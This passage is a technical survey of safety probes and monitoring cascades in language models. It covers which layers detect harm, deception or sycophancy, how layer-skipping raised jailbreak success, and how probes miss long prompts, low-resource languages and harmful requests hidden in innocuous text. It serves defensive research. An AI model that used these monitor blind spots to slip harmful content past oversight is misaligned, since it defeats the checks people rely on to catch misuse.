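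Csordás and colleagues trained small standard transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and the models learned to use more depth for later steps. A looped design showed the same effect more strongly. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model, they did not find this effect for most examples. Ordinary pretraining may therefore be why large models use a nearly fixed depth, but these experiments were exploratory and looked at only a few examples.

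### What each side measured

An exit rule records when one token's next-word prediction stops changing. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues measures which layers affect the processing of later tokens, and Hu and colleagues average over the tokens of a whole task. Individual tokens can vary widely while these averages barely change, because hard problems consist mostly of ordinary tokens. Schwethelm and colleagues found this in looped models, where exits varied from token to token but had similar distributions across workloads.

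A delay that affected only the rare words in a text would barely change an average over whole tasks. If 2% of tokens settled later than the others by 0.2 of the network's depth, the average would rise by only 0.004. The flat results are therefore good evidence that difficult requests as a whole don't move into later layers, but weak evidence about single rare terms. The copying experiment of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where rare words settled later, is the only one described so far that changes word frequency while keeping the task the same. Running the same prompts in Ouro or Huginn would show whether rare words also take more passes, but none of the work on looped models reports such a test.

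Zhu and colleagues tested separately how much knowledge a model stores and how well it uses that knowledge. They trained small models to memorise invented biographies. Models that made four passes through their layers stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that made one. But on an arithmetic task that required many steps, a two-layer model that made six passes got 78% of the hardest expressions right, compared with 7.5% for a single pass and 35% for an ordinary twelve-layer model. More depth helps a model combine what it knows, but it can't supply the meaning of a rare word that the model never learned in training.

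### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) looked at safety in standard models that skip layers, which none of these studies did. It tested add-ons that save computation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, by skipping some layers for some tokens. One add-on, FlexiDepth, can skip whole layers from 17 to 32, while another, DiffSkip, skips only the feed-forward networks. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response. The requests in WildJailbreak and HarmBench-HJ are disguised to get past a model's safety training, while the standard HarmBench requests are more direct.

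| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| HarmBench-HJ | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% |

The WildJailbreak figures are imprecise because they correspond to 8, 40 and 30 out of 96 requests, but the increases are too large to be chance. DiffSkip's results are hard to interpret because 92% of its WildJailbreak responses fell into repetition. Only 4% of FlexiDepth's did, so a general breakdown can't explain its harmful responses.

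Li and Harris found that the models still recognised the requests as harmful. Harmful intent was already detectable in intermediate layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the response was safe. They also cite earlier work in which a model failed to refuse harmful content even though that content remained recognisable inside it. Recognition and refusal therefore depend on different layers, so a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it.

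More computation did not always make responses safer. When Li and Harris restored skipped layers one at a time, some reduced the rate of harmful responses and others increased it. Their method, SafeDepth, learns which layers to run, using the safety of the complete response as its training signal. It lowered the harmful response rate on WildJailbreak to 30.21% with about a quarter less computation than FlexiDepth, but the full model's rate was 8.33%. In Ouro, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues report that harmful responses became rarer with every added pass, even beyond the four used in training. Accuracy on other tests began to fall beyond four passes.

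Restoring layers while the model read the prompt helped more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. This can be reconciled with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that upper layers have little effect on later tokens, because reading the prompt includes processing its last token, where the upper layers determine the first word of the answer. According to earlier work that Li and Harris cite, safety training can act mainly through the first few words of a response. A few upper layers at that one position could therefore determine whether the model refuses or complies, even if the upper layers matter little at most other positions.

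A monitor only needs the model to recognize that a request is harmful. FlexiDepth leaves the original weights unchanged and always runs the first 16 layers, so a probe at layer 16 (relative depth 0.5) would read the same activations from a prompt with or without FlexiDepth. Its output would therefore be the same, even though the model with FlexiDepth complied with five times as many of the WildJailbreak requests. If a late layer determines whether a model refuses a request, that alone is no reason to expect a mid-layer monitor to miss the request.

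Li and Harris did not sort the requests by how unusual their words or topics were. Jailbreak prompts are unusual in form, but the harm they ask for is often familiar and described in common words. Their results therefore don't show whether the middle layers would also reveal harm in a request like the one about the aunt's usufruct, where recognising the harm may depend on a single rare term.

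## Where safety monitors read, and how well they do there

Safety probes that read a single layer usually use one at a relative depth of about 0.3 to 0.6, and some monitors read every layer. The exact layer often makes little difference on inputs that resemble a probe's training examples. One of the clearest cases of probes missing a new kind of input comes from Google's work on Gemini. Those probes failed because of how they combined tokens, and the developers fixed the problem without changing the layer.

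### What "middle" means in practice

Researchers can find the best layer by training the same simple probe at every layer and comparing the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) does it for unsafe behaviour by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

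The table lists their best layers alongside those of other monitors, including a deception probe from Apollo Research that Bajwa and Poesio use for comparison. Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The F1 score for a class is high only if a classifier finds most members of the class and is usually right when it reports one. The tests differ too much for comparisons between rows.

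| Source | Model | Property | Layer | Relative depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Llama-3.3-70B | Deception | 22 of 80 | 0.28 | AUROC 0.964 on role-played lies |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | AUROC 1.000 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High stakes | 31 of 80 | 0.39 | Mean AUROC above 0.91 |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cyberattack requests | Halfway | 0.50 | Caught 91% of short attacks |
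| Jiao and Anderson | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe agent behaviour | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Macro-F1 81.6 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | AUROC 0.940 |
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Unsafe agent behaviour | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | Macro-F1 80.7 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | AUROC 0.949 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Claude Sonnet 4 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | All | 0 to 1 | About 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded |

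These layer numbers look more precise than they are. Bajwa and Poesio picked the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. For deception that was layer 12, but every layer from 11 to 20 reached at least 0.996. A monitor at layer 20, the best layer for high stakes, would have detected deception almost as well.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties need later layers. In their deception examples, the model is instructed to be either honest or deceptive and then begins to state a fact, of which the probe reads a median of only six tokens. The high-stakes examples describe whole situations, with a median of 58 tokens. Length can't be the full explanation, because the sycophancy examples are one-line replies and also need a late layer. But recognising sycophancy takes a comparison. The probe can't rely on agreement alone, because the model agrees with a user who is right in 29% of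 the examples without sycophancy.

Three properties, each with a different dataset, are weak evidence that complexity generally moves the best layer upwards, and none of the comparisons varied how rare the words or topics were. If complexity does have this effect, an unusual request that takes several steps to understand might also be easiest to read in later layers. Even so, when the best layer is at 0.63, a probe at 0.5 does somewhat worse but doesn't necessarily fail.

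McKenzie and colleagues trained on the same high-stakes data, and their best layer in a 70-billion-parameter model was layer 31, at a relative depth of 0.39. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models may identify the stakes earlier. That would be earlier only relative to total depth, since layer 31 comes after more processing than layer 20. The two groups also used different criteria to choose the layer.

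In another experiment, Bajwa and Poesio added a probe's direction to a transcript's token vectors and measured how far this changed the model's own judgement of the transcript. For the high-stakes probe, the effect was largest at layers 6 to 10, at least ten layers before the layer where high stakes was easiest to read. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that later tokens depend mainly on the lower half of the layers. A property can therefore be easiest to read well above the layers where it most affects how the model processes later text.

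All these layer choices were based on familiar examples. At layer 20, with a false-positive rate of 1%, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe caught 94.4% of high-stakes prompts from the same source as its training data, but only 7.3% on real conversations. They did not repeat the layer comparison on those conversations, so their results don't show whether another layer would have caught more.

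The probe of McKenzie and colleagues did much better on the same conversations, with an AUROC of about 0.96 compared with 0.755, even though it read at a shallower relative depth. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute to model size. When McKenzie and colleagues tested an 8B model in place of the 70B one, the average AUROC over all their test sets fell only from 0.916 to 0.887.

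### Why accuracy can fall after the middle

Jiao and Anderson's monitor, TACIT, runs the complete record of an agent's work (the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the results its tools return) through an open model and classifies the model's activations. In Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 on validation data rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. That 1.9-point fall is about the same size as the margin of error on the probe's test score. Cunningham and colleagues saw no clear fall in their early experiments.

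Any fall in performance at the last layer probably occurs because training shapes that layer to predict the next token, and much of what the model has worked out about the input may be irrelevant to that token. According to Jiao and Anderson, intermediate layers carry abstract meaning, and later layers convert it back into the form needed to generate text. For example, a record of a stolen password might end just where the agent is about to write "Done". The upper layers then need to prepare that word, whether or not they preserve the information about the theft.

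Their fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. They trained the same models to write "safe" or "unsafe" after each record, so the next token was the property the monitor detects. The best layer for a probe then moved from 22 to 33 in Qwen3-4B and from 16 to 32, the last layer, in Llama-3.1-8B. Late layers can evidently represent safety well when the output depends on it.

Jiao and Anderson also found that middle layers contained information that outputs did not reflect. They used 180 pairs of records in which the agent took the same action and only the tool's description differed. In one pair, the safe version of a login tool has fields named "username" and "password", while the unsafe version names them "u" and "p" without explanation, so the agent can't know which field is for the password.

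The researchers tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe record in each pair higher no more often than chance. A simple direction in their activations, estimated from other pairs, ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. Its accuracy peaked in intermediate layers. When the same edit affected a tool that the agent never used, the direction was right only 54% of the time in Qwen3-4B, so it did not simply detect poor documentation.

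This comparison favours the probe, because its direction came from pairs like those in the test, while the guards were used as released. It still shows that a model can represent a danger in its middle layers without flagging it in its output. Li and Harris found a similar separation between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In such cases, a monitor that reads the model's final answer would do worse than one that reads its middle layers.

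### Reading several layers together

Reading several layers avoids the need to choose one. TACIT's multi-layer version selects the most informative entries of each layer's vector and trains classifiers on the combined list. On the six test collections, this raised the average macro-F1 from 80.7 to 86.2 with Qwen3-4B and from 81.6 to 85.4 with Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the scores of several single-layer probes did almost as well, with 85.4 and 85.1. Part of the gain may therefore come from combining several imperfect classifiers, which often helps even when they all use the same information.

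When Jiao and Anderson stopped Qwen3-4B after layer 22, the multi-layer version still scored 85.3, so the top 14 layers added only 0.9 points. Stopping there should also cut the model's computation by about 39%, because TACIT runs its own copy of the model to judge records from other agents. A probe on the model that is answering the user would not save any computation this way, because that model needs all its layers to produce the answer.

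*Constitutional Classifiers++* seems to make a stronger case for reading many layers. Cunningham, Wei and their co-authors at Anthropic tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The upper layers may hold information that the middle layers lack, or more layers may give the probe more measurements to average over. Comparing equally large sets of lower and upper layers would help separate these explanations.

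A probe that reads every layer needs little compute. For a model with $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ numbers, it takes about $2Ld$ operations per token, or about 377,000 with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

Multi-layer reading has not solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs. When Jiao and Anderson trained on five of their collections and tested on the sixth, the average score of the single-layer Qwen3-4B probe fell to 62.6 and that of the multi-layer version to 65.7. The multi-layer version lost slightly more than the single-layer probe (20.5 points against 18.1), though it should have lost less if the unfamiliar collections had differed mainly in needing later layers. This doesn't rule out late signals, because the classifier learned to use the upper layers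 from the other five collections and might miss a useful upper-layer signal in the sixth.

Monitors may also miss inputs because of the kind of harm involved. Jiao and Anderson found that openly harmful content and unsafe tool use have almost perpendicular directions in the activations, and that a direction estimated for one kind of harm ranked examples of the other less accurately. A probe trained mostly on harmful content could therefore miss unsafe tool use at any layer.

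### How long inputs broke the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts, because the activations of very long ones don't fit in the training chips' memory. They tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code. In the harmful prompts, the request came before the code, after it, or just before its last part.

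The table shows how well some of the classifiers did. The last row is for a separate Gemini model instructed to read the prompt and judge it.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
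| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because of the dilution that Cunningham and colleagues had noted. In a mean over 900,000 tokens, a 300-token request determines only one part in 3,000 of the score. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to 1 across the prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh the request.

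Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt removes this dilution but creates the opposite problem, since every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. The moving-average probe, a design from Cunningham and colleagues, caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts. The repair by Kramár and colleagues combines the two approaches. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens,

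$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

and uses the highest window. A single odd token can no longer trigger an alarm so easily, and text outside the window can't dilute the score.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best designs also used maximum scores, and one of them missed 4.8% of the long attacks. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now uses in Gemini.

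The tests never varied the layer. A probe at half depth missed 99% of the long attacks, but a better probe at the same depth missed only 3%, so the middle layer contained the information needed to detect most of them. If the researchers had tried only the first probe, they could easily have concluded that long inputs resolve too late for a mid-layer monitor. When a mid-layer probe misses rare inputs, researchers likewise need to try a better probe at the same layer before attributing the misses to depth.

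Kramár and colleagues did not compare layers, so their results don't show that half depth is the best place to read. They list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

### Spending more on doubtful cases

A probe makes too many mistakes to block users on its own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. But they estimate that running a probe takes about a millionth of the compute needed to run the language models in their comparison. Developers therefore combine the two in a cascade, where the probe checks every input and a language model examines only some of them.

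The version in Kramár and colleagues has two thresholds. If $p$ is the probe's score,

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 . \end{cases}$$

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. A cascade costing roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still had a lower error than Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond a certain point made the results worse, because the probe had correctly classified some prompts that Flash misclassified.

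Anthropic's cascade monitors the exchange while Claude writes its answer. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe passed about 5.5% to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. At the chosen threshold, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

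The safeguards in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* combine a probe with an external classifier. They use 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation, which checked inputs and outputs with separate language models. The paper reports that they add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The combination is also more accurate than the classifier alone, because the mistakes of a probe and an external classifier are less similar than those of two external classifiers.

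Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, citing work in which targeted attacks fooled linear probes, though such attacks often need access to the model's weights. They advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

Their own cascade sends the language model the cases whose scores are closest to the median. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, the cascade matched that model's accuracy while running it on only 40% of the cases. This rule suits their test sets, where half the cases are high-stakes. In real traffic, where dangerous requests are rare, the median request would be ordinary, and the rule would send the language model mostly harmless text. An operator would have to choose the doubtful range another way, such as with the two thresholds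 above.

A cascade can also consist of a single probe that does more work when in doubt. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the vectors of all tokens at one layer to get $z$ and add increasingly complex terms to a linear probe:

$$s_n = w_0 + w^{\top} z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{kr} \left(u_{kr}^{\top} z\right)^k .$$

The added terms can respond to combinations of activations that a linear probe can't detect. After each term, the monitor converts $s_n$ to a probability and stops if that probability is below $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it would accept a prompt with a probability of 0.03 immediately but compute another term for a prompt with a probability of 0.4.

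Oldfield and colleagues tested the method at 16 layers across four models. In some models, the fuller versions were up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular kinds of harmful prompt. Stopping early performed about as well as the full version and took little more computation than a linear probe. But all the terms use the same $z$, so evaluating more of them can't add information that the model computes only in later layers.

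### What the first stage lets through

Cascades help with some weak signals because a probe that flags inputs for closer review, rather than blocking them, can use a much lower threshold. Anthropic's system flags about 110 times as much traffic as it refuses, so a harmful exchange only has to score higher than about 94.5% of traffic to be flagged.

An input that the first stage scores as confidently safe never gets that look. Suppose a share $e$ of harmful inputs scores above the lower threshold, and the rest of the system flags a share $r$ of those. The recall of the cascade is then

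$$\text{recall} = e \times r \le e .$$

If the probe forwards 95% of ordinary harmful requests to the language model and the model correctly flags 90% of these, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the probe forwards only 40% of the requests whose danger depends on a rare term, the cascade catches 36%. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 40%. The same limit applies to the systems at OpenAI that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, where a low-compute filter first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic.

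McKenzie and colleagues found that ordinary wording can lower a probe's score. Jokes sometimes lowered it, and so did putting a request for help with harassing people after a request for a Barcelona travel plan. The request about the aunt's usufruct is similar because it puts one serious term inside a cheerful note. If the note leads the probe to give the request a very low score, the request won't reach the second-stage model, which would process the term through all its layers and might recognise the danger.

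Anthropic's probe gets another chance once the answer contains plainer evidence, but the Gemini probes in Kramár and colleagues' tests judged only the prompt.

A developer could also add a probe at a later layer to the first stage and pass on any input that either probe flags. This would add negligible computation, but the second stage could still check only as many inputs as before, so each probe would need a slightly stricter threshold. The second probe would help with late signals but not with weak ones, and the stricter thresholds could make the cascade miss some ordinary harmful requests that a single probe would have passed on.

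## Safety probes tested on unusual inputs

The most direct test of the claim so far uses languages that are rare in a model's training data. A request in Amharic is unusual for both the model and a probe trained on English, and researchers can compare it with the same request in English. Such probes can work almost perfectly in Amharic or do little better than guessing, depending on which harmless requests they have to distinguish from harmful ones. They failed even when they read layers above the middle, so reading even later layers would probably not have helped much. Tests in English suggest that misses have other causes, mainly the probes' thresholds and training examples.

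### Easy and hard negatives

A probe learns to separate harmful requests from the particular harmless ones in its training set. Researchers often pair AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. These sets differ so much that a classifier can tell them apart while hardly recognising harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained classifiers on these sets using only counts of words or character sequences. The classifiers separated new AdvBench requests from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987. Even punctuation can be enough to tell the two sets apart. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes that AdvBench requests end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions typically do not.

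Harmless examples like Alpaca's are easy negatives. Hard negatives are harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so a probe has to detect what the request asks for. For the request about the aunt's usufruct, a hard negative would be the same cheerful note with "usufruct" replaced by "magazine subscription".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of hard negatives. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as one about killing a person.

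### English probes in nine other languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained linear probes on English prompts and applied them unchanged to machine translations into nine languages. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers). The easy condition tested whether a probe could separate AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions, and the hard condition tested whether it could separate unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones. For each condition, they chose the layer with the highest AUROC in English and used it for every other language.

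The table gives the AUROC for each language. The second column shows how much training data is available in the language.

| Language | Data | Qwen, easy (layer 13) | Qwen, hard (layer 23) | Aya, easy (layer 3) | Aya, hard (layer 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (source) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
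| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The Qwen probe worked almost as well in Amharic as in English when the negatives were easy. With hard negatives, it still worked well in the high-resource languages but much less well in the three with the least data. For Amharic, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

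XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Balani and Panda use 200 harmful prompts but describe them as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which would make the test meaningless if it were true. Their counts match the original dataset, so the error is probably only in the description. The easy and hard conditions also take their harmful prompts from different datasets (AdvBench and XSTest), so the harmless prompts alone don't explain the drop in performance between the conditions.

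### A later layer, but still a weak signal

With hard negatives, the best layer moved from a relative depth of 0.46 to 0.82 in Qwen and from 0.09 to 0.63 in Aya. A monitor at half depth would therefore read both models before the best layer for hard cases. Balani and Panda suggest that recognising harm itself takes more computation than recognising surface cues, which would support the claim that difficult inputs resolve later.

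However, the English scores used to choose these layers were nearly perfect. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, an AUROC of 0.997 means that the probe ranked 150 of the 50,000 pairs wrongly. A single harmful prompt that scored below 150 harmless ones could account for all of these errors, so one or two prompts could decide which layer came out best. The best layer for easy negatives also depends on the set-up. Schwarz also trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, but used a modified version of the same Qwen model and a different way of combining tokens, and found the best layer at a depth of about 0.71 instead of 0.46.

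In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes more strictly on XSTest by holding out whole types of prompt, such as questions that use an alarming word in a harmless sense, together with their unsafe counterparts. Probes on four models without chat training reached an AUROC of only 0.878 to 0.931 in English, which leaves more room for layers to differ. The typical best layer was at a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.85, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 depending on which types were held out. Hard distinctions may therefore be easiest to read somewhat above the middle, but the exact depth is very uncertain.

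A probe at layer 23 of 28 reached an AUROC of at most 0.79 on requests in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. If these requests only took longer to resolve, a probe that late should do well on them. Late resolution therefore doesn't explain the failures in these languages, even if the best layer for hard cases is late. The signal looks weak even near the top of the model, and a monitor moved from the middle to layer 23 would still miss many of these requests.

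Balani and Panda fitted probes at every layer but report the other languages only at the layer that was best for English in each condition, so how well probes at the middle layers do on those languages is unknown. They might do worse, which would mean that part of the signal appears late. They might also do better. If upper layers mainly prepare the output, as Jiao and Anderson suggest, Amharic and English could differ more there than in the middle, and an English-trained probe would transfer best from the middle. A weak signal also fits the results of *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), which found across 18 languages that the separation between harmful and harmless requests levels off by mid-depth and does not recover in later layers for lower-resource languages.

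### Translation quality and word fragments

Bad translations could produce the same collapse. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English with the same system and compared them with the originals. They used chrF, which measures shared sequences of characters and gives identical texts a score of 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but the AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 from the easy to the hard condition in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, those with less training data still tended to have larger falls after controlling for chrF, with partial correlations of about 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya.

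This control is rather coarse for XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts can differ by a word or two. A single translation error could turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one while changing few characters. Some prompts also depend on an English word with two meanings. "Where can I buy a can of coke?" is a hard negative because "coke" can mean cocaine, but a translator may have to choose one meaning.

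Another possible cause is fertility, measured here as the number of tokens per English word. In Qwen it ranged from 1.1 in Mandarin to 8.2 in Telugu. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger falls (correlations of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya). When Balani and Panda included both chrF and fertility in the analysis, the amount of training data no longer had a statistically significant effect, and neither did fertility. Nine languages are too few to separate the two.

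Hindi is an exception in Qwen. It needs 5.3 tokens per word, about as many as Amharic, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. In Aya, Hindi needs less than half as many tokens as Amharic, so the small fall in its AUROC is less surprising there.

Splitting words into many fragments could delay a signal, but Busigin and Pinter measured only short delays for common English words. Words in Amharic or Telugu may take longer, but their delay would have to be several times as long as the English one to last until layer 23 of 28. If fragmentation is the cause, the model more likely never assembles some of the words.

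### Lost signal or shifted threshold

An earlier study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), reached a more hopeful conclusion. It tested 23 languages in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. To check whether the models still represented the harm, Aziz and colleagues estimated a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages. They scored requests in all 23 languages by how far the activations they produced lay along this direction.

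This direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and well above chance even in the worst cases. The layers were at relative depths of about 0.31 to 0.54, a range that many monitors use. But harmful requests got lower scores in low-resource languages, so a threshold chosen on high-resource languages could miss them. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

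Some errors remained even with better thresholds. Aziz and colleagues used a related classifier, calibrated with 32 examples of each class, to trigger refusals. Of the harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse, the classifier had missed 94% in Gemma, 50% in Llama and 32% in Qwen. It had flagged the rest as harmful, but this did not make the models refuse.

A wrong threshold can't explain the collapse Balani and Panda found, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks requests. If every Amharic score fell by the same amount, the old threshold would miss more harmful requests, but the AUROC would not change. Balani and Panda point out that Aziz and colleagues used clearly harmless prompts as negatives, which may have hidden how weak the signal was. The two results are compatible if the model represents enough of an Amharic question about killing a person to separate it from a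 recipe, but not from a question about killing a computer process. Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of the signal can't explain many of the failures.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote versions that fitted the local culture, so bad translation is a less likely explanation here. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average vector of safe prompts from that of harmful ones. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the result for English and $r_\ell$ the result for another language, the share of the English signal that remains is

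$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

A value of 10% means that harmful prompts differ from safe ones along the English direction by a tenth as much as they do in English. At layer 16, around the middle of the models, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and about 27% for Swahili in Llama. For the directly translated prompts, half of the values were negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average.

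Even when the share is small but positive, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above safe ones if scores within a language vary little, though a threshold taken from English would miss most of the harmful ones. This would fit the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues saw. The negative values are harder to reconcile with their results, but the two groups used different prompts, layers and languages for the direction.

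Oppong and colleagues also report the result closest to a late signal in these studies. A probe trained on English gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe at most layers, with isolated increases in late layers. For Swahili in Llama, the probability was higher and rose in later layers. But a probe's scores can rise for both harmful and safe prompts, so these increases don't show that it separated the two better. In Mistral, the probe also gave harmful Swahili prompts a high probability of being unsafe, even though the direction it learned from English pointed the wrong way. Oppong and colleagues add that splitting words into fragments, which is severe in Amharic, probably distorts their measurements.

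The low scores also don't prove that the models fail to represent harm in these languages. Balani and Panda trained their probes only on English and tested them on translations of the training examples. The probes may have done well in French partly because the model gives a French translation nearly the same vector as the English original, and poorly in Amharic partly because it doesn't. Harm could still be readable in Amharic along a different direction. To test this, researchers would need to train probes on hard negatives in Amharic at both a middle and a late layer. If the probes worked at both layers, the signal would be neither late nor weak, and the English training data would be the likely cause of the low scores.

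### Hard negatives in English

A similar test already exists for English. Schwarz collected 450 pairs of requests on the same topic and with similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might involve adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation. The main results come from 70 of the pairs. Schwarz first tested probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, then trained new probes on some of the pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. The broad test in the table measures how well probes separate new AdvBench requests from safe XSTest prompts.

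| Classifier | Training examples | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, five models | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Activation probes, three models | Matched pairs | Not tested | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | Matched pairs | Not tested | 0.954–0.955 |

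The successful probes in the third row read layers at relative depths of about 0.41 to 0.54. In two of the three models, this was earlier than the layer the failed probe read. The middle layers therefore contained enough information to separate these pairs, and the failed probes had learned the wrong distinction. The successful probes also read different tokens and used different types of classifier, so the training examples may not explain all of the improvement.

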